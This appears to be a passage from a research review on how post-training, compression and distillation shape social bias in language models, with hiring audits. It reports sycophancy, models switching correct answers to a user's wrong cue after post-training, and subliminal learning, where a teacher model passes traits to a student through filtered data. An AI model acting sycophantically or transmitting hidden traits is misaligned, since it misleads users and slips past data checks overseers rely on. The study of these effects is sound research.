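Two facts make the patching results less surprising. First, restoring the group word straight after the first layer undoes most of the noise, so it should recover much of the preference in almost any model. Second, post-training barely changed OLMo 2's weights. The median cosine similarity between matching sets of weights was 0.995, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Networks this similar should be able to use each other's activations, but even a small change in weights can have a large effect on what a model writes.

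The noise removed only about 40% of OLMo 2's gender preference. Either some information about the group remained despite the noise, or much of the preference has little to do with the group, perhaps because the stereotyped word is more common.

Yahia and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and used patching only on models with 1 to 1.5 billion. Most of their results come from the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made sentences. They also tried the multiple-choice test BBQ, but the smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters whatever the question.

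They argue that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that standard post-training did little to change these associations, because they did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes.

### More female characters

Tests that use stories give different results. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined 19,200 short narratives that Olmo 3 7B wrote about people in 15 occupations. The study used the base model and the versions saved after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Half of the prompts stated the person's gender. The other half left the choice to the model, and a classifier identified the gender from the finished story.

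The odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The margins of error overlap considerably, so the increase over the base model is better established than the increase from one stage to the next. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued the opening of a story while the later versions followed an instruction to write one.

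Even before this shift, the base model made characters female more often than women's share of the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked, so the shift did not correct a shortage of women. Post-training widened the difference in all but the most male-dominated of the 15 occupations where they measured its effect. Some hiring audits, discussed in a later section, have also found that models favour women.

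The instruction-tuning data doesn't obviously explain Olmo 3's preference for female characters. Female words appeared 7.7% more often than male ones across roughly 2.1 million examples, or odds of only about 1.08 to 1, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. A count over the whole dataset could miss an imbalance that appears only in its stories. Other models wrote much of Olmo 3's post-training data and may have passed on the preference, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test either explanation.

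Although the model wrote more female characters, it still treated men and women differently. When the prompt stated the gender, post-training made the content of stories about men much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after instruction tuning and was not statistically significant after the later stages. The base model had written more varied stories about women than about men, so post-training reversed the difference.

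### Why both findings can be right

A model's default gender can change while its ranking of occupations stays the same. In this invented example, post-training multiplies the odds of a female character by 3.14 in every occupation:

| Occupation | Female characters, base model | Female characters, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 5% | 14% |
| Engineer | 30% | 57% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% |

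The typical engineer is now a woman, but mechanics are still mostly men and nurses almost always women. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern. Across all versions of the model, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters, so tripling both would still leave a large gap. Their regression can't test whether the ranking of occupations changed, because it assumes that each stage multiplies the odds equally for every occupation. But the results for individual occupations show that the male-dominated ones remained the least likely to have female characters. Thaler and colleagues had also found that some of the old pattern survived when post-training raised women's share in an earlier OLMo model.

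Yahia and colleagues' overall scores could easily fail to show a general shift of this kind, because a move towards women strengthens the stereotype about nurses and weakens the one about mechanics, and the two changes partly cancel in an average. This explanation is an inference, since the two teams studied different models with different tests.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) provides more direct evidence that post-training can keep an internal representation but change its effect. AlDahoul and Zaki asked models to judge whether claims posted online were true. Each claim came with several versions of the same invented poster, who was a line cook or warehouse lead in some versions and an accountant or executive in others.

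When the person posting a claim had a lower-status job, the base version of OLMo 2 32B was slightly more likely to judge the claim true, and the post-trained version was slightly more likely to judge it false. The researchers traced this reversal to instruction tuning. They could identify the poster's job from the model's activations with almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training, so better detection of the job does not explain the change. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with lower-status jobs moved the base model towards "true" and the tuned versions towards "false".

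The effect on the probabilities was under one percentage point. In the final verdicts, post-training mainly removed a slight leniency towards lower-status posters. The effect also depended on the training recipe. The open recipe Tülu 3 produced suspicion of lower-status posters in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Meta's own post-training of the same base model did not. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested showed more suspicion of lower-status posters than of higher-status ones.

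### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of instruction data from that of the pretrained model, which comparing a model before and after post-training can't do. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and repeated each combination with three random seeds.

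The researchers studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. One is the framing effect, where people prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". To measure a bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing a misleading element. For example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74%.

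Models with the same pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a great deal, and only the first was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

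A bias that begins in pretraining may become clear only after tuning. One test measured whether a believable conclusion affected the model's judgement of a valid argument. T5's score went from −0.03 before instruction tuning to 0.50 afterwards, and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models still leaned in their original direction, so pretraining apparently influenced that direction. The pretraining data may not be the only cause, because T5 and OLMo also differ in size and design.

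### Biases that begin in post-training

Post-training has a much larger role in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue was a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the model. The table counts the times a cue changed a correct answer to the wrong one it pointed to.

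| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts may exaggerate the difference, because a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers to lose. Among questions that OLMo 2 could answer without the cue, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning.

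Qwen2.5 is a clear exception. Its developer used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the exception, although they could not test the idea. If they are right, a "base" model can acquire behaviors from another model's post-training before its own post-training begins.

Stereotypes and sycophancy probably have different origins. A stereotype links a group with a trait, and web text contains many such links. Sycophancy concerns how a model responds to a user's message. Learning to predict the next word of a web page does little to make a model defer to a reader, whereas instruction tuning trains it to act on the user's words. Cognitive biases also depend on the wording of the prompt, but Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining influences their direction. Evidence about the origin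 of one of these biases therefore doesn't establish the origin of the others.

Post-training data can also have its own slant. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models on answers to opinion surveys, mixing the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions. When the models answered questions covered in training without reasoning first, they generally leaned further than the data did towards the group whose views made up more of the mix.

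The researchers then tried to remove the political lean from Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly even mix worked no matter how strong the original lean was. Preference training on an even mix left the model close to where it started, and strongly partisan versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing views. Some kinds of post-training can therefore remove a bias if the data addresses it directly. But Liu and colleagues had created the lean in an earlier round of tuning, and a bias from pretraining might be harder to remove.

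### Passing one test and failing another

A post-trained model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but still follow it in a less obvious task. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 did very well on existing bias tests. When a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to 98% of the time.

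The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, the sorting task that inspired the earlier work on word embeddings. They gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels beside each. For "girl" and "boy", for example, the score is the share of words labelled "girl" that belong to the humanities, plus the share of words labelled "boy" that belong to science, minus 1. A score of 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum. In one reply, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in science, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another reply, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black".

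Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across the eight models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* later applied the same kind of test to medical topics, using models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat, and found an average score of 0.38.

Bai and colleagues did not test the base versions, so these results show that bias can remain after post-training, but not whether post-training reduced it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training made implicit bias worse, which they attribute to models becoming less sensitive to race. Yahia and colleagues found slight declines in racial stereotypes, which could have been due to chance, but they measured sentence probabilities rather than answers to a word task.

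It is also debatable what the word task measures. The prompt asks for one of two labels and offers no neutral choice, so a model may just be completing a familiar pattern. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long disagreed about what the original test measures in people. Bai and colleagues don't consider a score of zero the goal, because a model needs some knowledge of stereotypes to recognise them.

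They therefore also tested decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to choose the white candidate for the executive job. Across tasks, a one-point increase in the association score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But GPT-4 did the word task and made the decision in the same prompt, and the decisions closely resembled the word lists, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

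The bias was weaker when the researchers described one person and asked a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 recommended science for 91% of female students and the humanities for 100%. An employer who asks a hiring tool to judge each applicant separately may therefore see less of this bias than one who asks it to divide two jobs between two people.

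## What compression does to bias in current language models

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that efforts to make models smaller or more efficient appeared to amplify bias. Much of the early evidence came from image networks, such as those Hooker studied. Researchers have since tested language models with billions of weights, mostly after quantization, which needs no retraining and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. They have found more stereotyping in some compressed models and less in others, and whether stereotyping increases or decreases can depend on the test.

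### From 16 bits to three

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) compressed four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, and one version each of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1.

The researchers compressed the models with three methods. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most to the layer's output, so that rounding damages them less. SmoothQuant also rounds the activations. The researchers tested seven settings, with weights of 8, 4 or 3 bits. Storing Llama's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced its size from 15 gigabytes to 5.3. For two settings, including the 3-bit one, the researchers simulated the rounding without shrinking the files.

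They ran 13 benchmarks, nine of them tests of bias. One was the part of BBQ in which the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". They scored it as follows:

bias score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek's Llama 8B | DeepSeek's Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
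| Original | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 5.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 13.0 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

At 3 bits, Llama's score more than tripled while Qwen's stayed the same. Llama also lost far more general ability. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.1% to 42.6%, while Qwen's fell from 79.7% to 74.6%.

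Models with 8-bit weights mostly behaved like the originals, but on BBQ all three 8-bit versions of Llama had significantly higher bias scores than the original, at 5.3 to 5.9. When the text did contain the answer, quantization barely changed any model's bias score.

Results on decisions were more erratic. One test compared how often the models predicted a high income for men and for women. The original Llama had a gap of 6.1 percentage points. With 8-bit weights, it was 13.8 points after GPTQ and 0.6 after AWQ. The test has only 200 prompts and the researchers ran each model once, so a handful of changed answers could account for much of this difference.

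### Why two kinds of test disagree

Heavy quantization seemed to reduce bias on RedditBias, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a more and a less stereotyped sentence. At 3 bits, the score fell from 73.4 to 66.7 for Llama and from 72.2 to 61.7 for DeepSeek's Llama, closer to the ideal of 50. But the same 3-bit Llama gave many more stereotyped answers on BBQ. On WinoBias, where the models wrote out which person a pronoun referred to, quantization also tended to widen the accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict it.

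Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantized models gave lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence, by similar amounts. They concluded that the models scored better because they had become less certain. An equal drop would not change the score by itself, because the score depends only on which sentence is more probable. But rounding errors also differ from sentence to sentence, and they can change which one is more probable when the probabilities are close.

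In a hypothetical example, a model picks the stereotype in 75 of 100 pairs, and rounding reverses a random 20% of its choices. The model loses 15 of the 75 stereotyped choices and gains 5 from the other 25 pairs, so its score falls to 65. Random reversals pull any score towards 50, whether or not the model's associations with the groups have changed.

When a model has to write an answer, the same damage can push the score the other way. To answer an ambiguous BBQ question correctly, it has to notice that the text doesn't settle the matter. A model that loses some of this ability will guess more often, as in this invented example:

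| Version | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Compressed | 70 | 21 | 9 | 12 |

In both the compressed and uncompressed models, 70% of the guesses follow the stereotype. The bias score triples only because the compressed model guesses three times as often. Marcuzzi and colleagues saw something similar in a test that let models decline to choose between people of different sexes or races. The compressed models declined less often.

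They also looked at what the models wrote. In one WinoBias sentence, an attendant reminds a driver "to pick up the boss", and the word "her" shows that the driver is a woman. The 3-bit version of DeepSeek's Qwen reasoned that "her" must refer to a woman, assumed that the woman was the attendant, and made its later steps fit that mistake.

The idea that a weakened model falls back on stereotypes is still an interpretation. It rests partly on a few such examples, and Marcuzzi and colleagues say they have not established a cause. Some of their results don't fit this interpretation well. SmoothQuant with 4-bit weights cut Llama's MMLU accuracy to 47.5% but lowered its BBQ bias score. AWQ at 4 bits slightly raised Llama's MMLU accuracy, to 64.8%, while its bias score nearly doubled.

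### Less toxic text on request

Quantization usually made the models' writing less toxic. The researchers told the models to continue the openings of Wikipedia articles in a toxic way. Llama did so 88.9% of the time before compression, 76.6% after 4-bit AWQ and 52.4% after 3-bit AWQ. For Qwen, the figures were 56.5%, 50.4% and 19.4%. Compressed models often wrote less, but the original models remained more toxic even when limited to similar lengths. Differences in toxicity between groups rarely changed by more than five points.

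The prompts asked for toxic text, so part of the decline may be due to the compressed models being worse at following instructions. The researchers tried to allow for this by discarding replies that another model judged unusable. The results are still weak evidence of how often a compressed assistant would insult someone who asked an ordinary question.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

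Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared individual answers before and after compression. They made five compressed versions of each of ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on about 85,000 questions.

Many of a model's answers changed even when its average bias did not change significantly. On BBQ and on a word-association test adapted from Bai and colleagues, 13–14% of answers changed. In a set of longer conversations, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased. The 21% figure is probably too high because it depends on an automatic judge. When a person checked a sample of that judge's decisions on other writing tasks, only 64% of the changes it flagged were real.

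The model's uncertainty largely predicted which answers would change. Hua and colleagues measured it with normalised entropy:

uncertainty = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the *K* possible answers) / ln *K*

Here *p* is the probability of each answer. Uncertainty is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it spreads it equally across the answers. With two answers, a 95% to 5% split gives 0.29 and a 60% to 40% split gives 0.97. Answers with an uncertainty above 0.66 changed 10–20% of the time, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time in most tests. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its answers changed. This suggests that uncertainty partly causes the changes, although the training may have altered other things too.

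Changes in bias depended more on the number of bits than on the size of the model. Average bias changed significantly in about 2% of comparisons for 8-bit versions and in 9–13% for the various 4-bit versions. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Compression reduced bias against some groups and increased it against others. Across the compressed versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people on BBQ fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. The extremes the paper reports, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from two different models, although it describes them as changes within one. Across all ten models, the changes for these groups were only −1.1% and +1.6%. With so many combinations of model, method and group, a few large swings could arise by chance. The study is therefore better evidence that compression makes answers unstable than that it consistently harms a particular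 group.

Hua and colleagues found almost no significant changes in average bias on BBQ, although Marcuzzi and colleagues found large ones for Llama. The difference may come from how the two teams obtained answers. Hua and colleagues took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, while Marcuzzi and colleagues had the models reason step by step and write out an answer, which gives an early error more chance to affect later steps.

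An applicant close to the hiring tool's cut-off might therefore pass with the original model and fail with the compressed one.

### Rounding with a penalty for stereotypes

Ordinary GPTQ chooses rounded weights that keep each layer's output on some sample text close to the original output. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, added a penalty for treating stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences differently. Their method looks for rounded weights *W*′ that minimise:

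‖*WX*<sub>0</sub> − *W*′*X*<sub>0</sub>‖² + ‖*WX*<sub>1</sub> − *W*′*X*<sub>1</sub>‖² + *α*‖*W*′(*X*<sub>0</sub> − *X*<sub>1</sub>)‖²

*W* stands for the original weights, and *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>1</sub> are the layer's inputs for the two sentences in a pair. The first two terms keep the output for each sentence close to the original. The third term grows as the rounded layer's outputs for the two sentences move apart, and *α* sets how much that term counts. The researchers used 4,212 sentence pairs from StereoSet and set *α* to 0.1.

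They tested the result on UnQover, a set of questions whose right answer is "unknown", as in the ambiguous part of BBQ. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | Fair-GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
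| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% |

Fair-GPTQ improved on ordinary GPTQ in four of these five models. The instruction-tuned Mistral was far more accurate than before compression, so the penalty did more than repair the damage from rounding. Llama regained most of the accuracy it had lost under ordinary GPTQ. The measured effect of ordinary GPTQ on Llama also depended heavily on the test, since it halved accuracy on UnQover but raised it on BBQ from 37.8% to 48.6%.

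The compressed models ran as fast as those made with ordinary GPTQ, but they lost some general ability. The instruction-tuned Mistral answered 75.1% of school science questions correctly, compared with 78.5% after ordinary GPTQ. An older model, OPT 6.7B, became noticeably worse at predicting text. A stronger penalty helped only up to a point. Mistral's UnQover accuracy reached 75.5% with *α* at 0.25 but dropped to 39.5% at 0.5, where the model also got worse at completing everyday descriptions.

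The method also depends on someone having written suitable sentence pairs. Bias did not fall when the researchers used unrelated pairs. Even with suitable pairs, OPT's bias score on BBQ questions that contained the answer rose for disability and race, though it fell for nationality, gender and religion.

### Pruned and distilled language models

Earlier studies suggested that compression could reduce bias. In *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) tested BERT-era models on CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is again 50. Quantizing RoBERTa to 8 bits lowered its gender score from 60.2 to 53.6. DistilBERT, which distills BERT from 110 million parameters to 66 million, scored 47.0 on race, compared with BERT's 62.3.

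The tests used only sentence probabilities and embeddings, so blurred probabilities could have produced much of this improvement. On StereoSet, distillation reduced stereotyping but also greatly reduced the models' preference for sensible endings over unrelated ones. Some scores worsened. Quantizing the larger version of BERT, for example, raised its race score from 60.4 to 63.1.

Xu and Hu (2022) found that GPT-2 became steadily less toxic with more distillation, while its social bias improved only slightly (cited in Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*). Xu and Hu also found that small models trained without a teacher were more toxic than distilled ones, so smaller size alone does not explain the drop in toxicity.

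Kirsten and colleagues tested quantization and pruning on chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They pruned half of the weights without any retraining. In one version, they removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that computer chips can exploit. Marcuzzi and colleagues summarise the results as showing that this kind of pruning tended to reduce bias, while AWQ quantization increased it. But of the three models, AWQ made only Mistral significantly more likely to agree with stereotypes.

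Some changes did not follow a familiar stereotype. Kirsten and colleagues asked Mistral whether a man, a woman or a non-binary person should get a backstage pass at a festival. The original model's answer was that the choice should not depend on gender. After 4-bit quantization, its answer was the non-binary person.

Evidence on newer distilled models is mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher had a stereotype rate of 10.5% on ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models. The gap in toxicity was much smaller, at 20.3% compared with 17.7%. But Marcuzzi and colleagues found DeepSeek's distilled models generally fairer and less toxic than the ordinary Llama and Qwen models, though slightly more biased on ambiguous BBQ questions. The DeepSeek models are the same size as the ordinary versions and learned to reason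 at length from R1, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of making a model smaller.

Removing a bias from the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will be free of it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods and found that students often relied more than their teachers on misleading correlations. The debiasing carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size, which limits its use for making much smaller models. Starting the student from the teacher's weights was one of three changes that improved the results.

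Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, suggest that distillation may preserve rare behaviours, like rare groups, less well than common ones, partly because the text used for it contains few examples of them. They studied truthfulness and ethical judgement rather than social bias, but the same could happen to a teacher model's tendency to answer "unknown".

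### Traits that pass from teacher to student

More data helps average out a teacher model's random errors, but it doesn't stop its student model from copying errors that are all in the same direction. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes this point about statistical bias, meaning any systematic error, and the same reasoning applies to a teacher that consistently underrates one group.

Some models, such as Olmo 3, learn from text that another model wrote, without being trained to match that model's probabilities. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on different mixtures of real and generated text. Bias in the generated text made the models worse at tasks directly related to that bias. The three remedies they tried worked for some tasks and biases but not others.

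Filtering the generated text may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful behaviour could pass between models in the same way. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) later found the effect in models that also process images, where it grew stronger with more training data from the teacher.

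It is unclear whether stereotypes spread this way. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged that the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple and that they did not know how the transfer worked. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, so it is a less likely route from Alibaba's Qwen3 to Olmo 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers who use other methods have less reason to worry about it.

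### Whether compression still amplifies bias

The 2021 statement no longer holds as a general rule for language models. After correcting for the number of tests, Hua and colleagues found a significant change in average bias in only 11.4% of their comparisons, and increases were about as common as decreases. The statement is better supported for written answers from heavily compressed models, where Marcuzzi and colleagues found more stereotyping overall, though the effect ranged from no change to a tripled score. With 8-bit weights, a large increase is unlikely but possible.

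Both studies tested models in English with at most 14 billion parameters, so neither shows what happens in the largest models or in other languages. Proskurina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and others as evidence that quantization has particularly strong effects on multilingual models, especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Gonçalves and Strubell cite two studies in which pruning had a beneficial effect on bias in multilingual text, so pruning may behave differently. A vendor whose tool reads résumés in Arabic or Hindi can't assume that English benchmark results apply.

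## Whether biased models produce unequal outcomes

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models write and which associations they contain. There is less evidence on how often a biased model leads to someone being denied an interview or misdiagnosed. Hiring is the best-studied case, but nearly all the hiring evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers give a model invented or altered applications and record its answers, and no employer acts on them. These audits can measure a gap between groups quite precisely. Most can't trace the gap to pretraining data, because they test only the finished model and its developer rarely discloses the training data.

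### Two early audits with opposite results

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models derived from Mistral 7B that turn a whole document into a list of numbers, much as word embeddings do for single words. They added names to 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés whose numbers were most similar to the description's, then checked whether names typical of Black and white Americans appeared equally often among them.

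White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test that compared them. These are percentages of tests, not of applicants, so they don't show how many people would lose an interview.

The preferences did not follow the make-up of each occupation. Women's names sometimes did better for engineering jobs, for example, although women held only 15.4% of those jobs in the United States. Wilson and Caliskan concluded that the models generally favored white and male names rather than reflecting stereotypes about particular jobs.

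They also came closer than most auditors to linking the gap with pretraining data. Their original white names, chosen to reflect the American population, were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in Dolma, the public dataset behind OLMo. When they switched to equally rare white names, the result reversed, with Black names having an advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original preference may therefore have come from how often a name appeared in the training data, rather than from what was written about people with that name.

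The evidence linking training data to unequal outcomes is still incomplete. Dolma is only a substitute for Mistral's training data, which is secret, and the rarer white names, such as Wilbert and Aileen, may suggest an older applicant.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite preference. They used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 801 people who had supplied both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, changing names and pronouns to suggest different combinations of race and sex. Eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated every version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

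The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. As far as the researchers knew, the Texas district used no algorithm to assess applicants, so these ratings affected nobody's career.

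Wilson and Caliskan used models tuned for search to measure similarity, while Gaebler and colleagues asked chat assistants for a judgement. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that post-training, which discourages openly discriminatory answers, may leave behind biases that are hard to predict.

They also warn that swapping names is a narrow test. A model that was never shown names or pronouns would pass it perfectly, but it could still give people lower scores because of other details associated with their group.

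### Which groups newer models favour

Gao and colleagues ran a larger audit in 2026. They asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements, using 24,024 pairs of invented profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs. It called back only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

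None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. The table gives the gap in callback rates, in percentage points, for five of the models. Neither gap for GPT-5.4 mini was statistically significant.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
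| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Among the later models, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap by race, at 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap by gender, at 5.80 points in favour of women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed a bias from pretraining data and later moved some models towards neutrality. They tested no base models, so this is a hypothesis. It also relies on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and other audits of that model reached the opposite result. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority candidates higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes an earlier benchmark on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were both biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The direction of the gap evidently depends on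 the task as well as the model's age.

A model might also favour women at one stage of hiring and men at another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés from a public collection. They wrote 12 versions of each résumé, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

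The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o mini in the recruiter's role, the difference was $899 a year. Differences between races were less consistent.

Part of this gap came from the résumés' wording, which described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. With the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played the recruiter, but in only one when they played the senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

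The design of a test can also change its result. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Keita and colleagues also cite a test in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An average over all Black applicants could hide the lower scores for Black men.

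*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. A Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. An audit that compares only men with women would miss this. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and the order of the candidates affected results about as much as the demographic differences under study. It also describes mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

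### Older applicants before and after post-training

To find out when a hiring bias begins, researchers need to test a model before and after post-training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) did this with ten open models, including Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and the model chose which candidate to call back. The researchers changed one candidate's name to suggest race and sex, and the graduation date to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. They repeated each choice 20 times, putting each candidate first in half of the trials.

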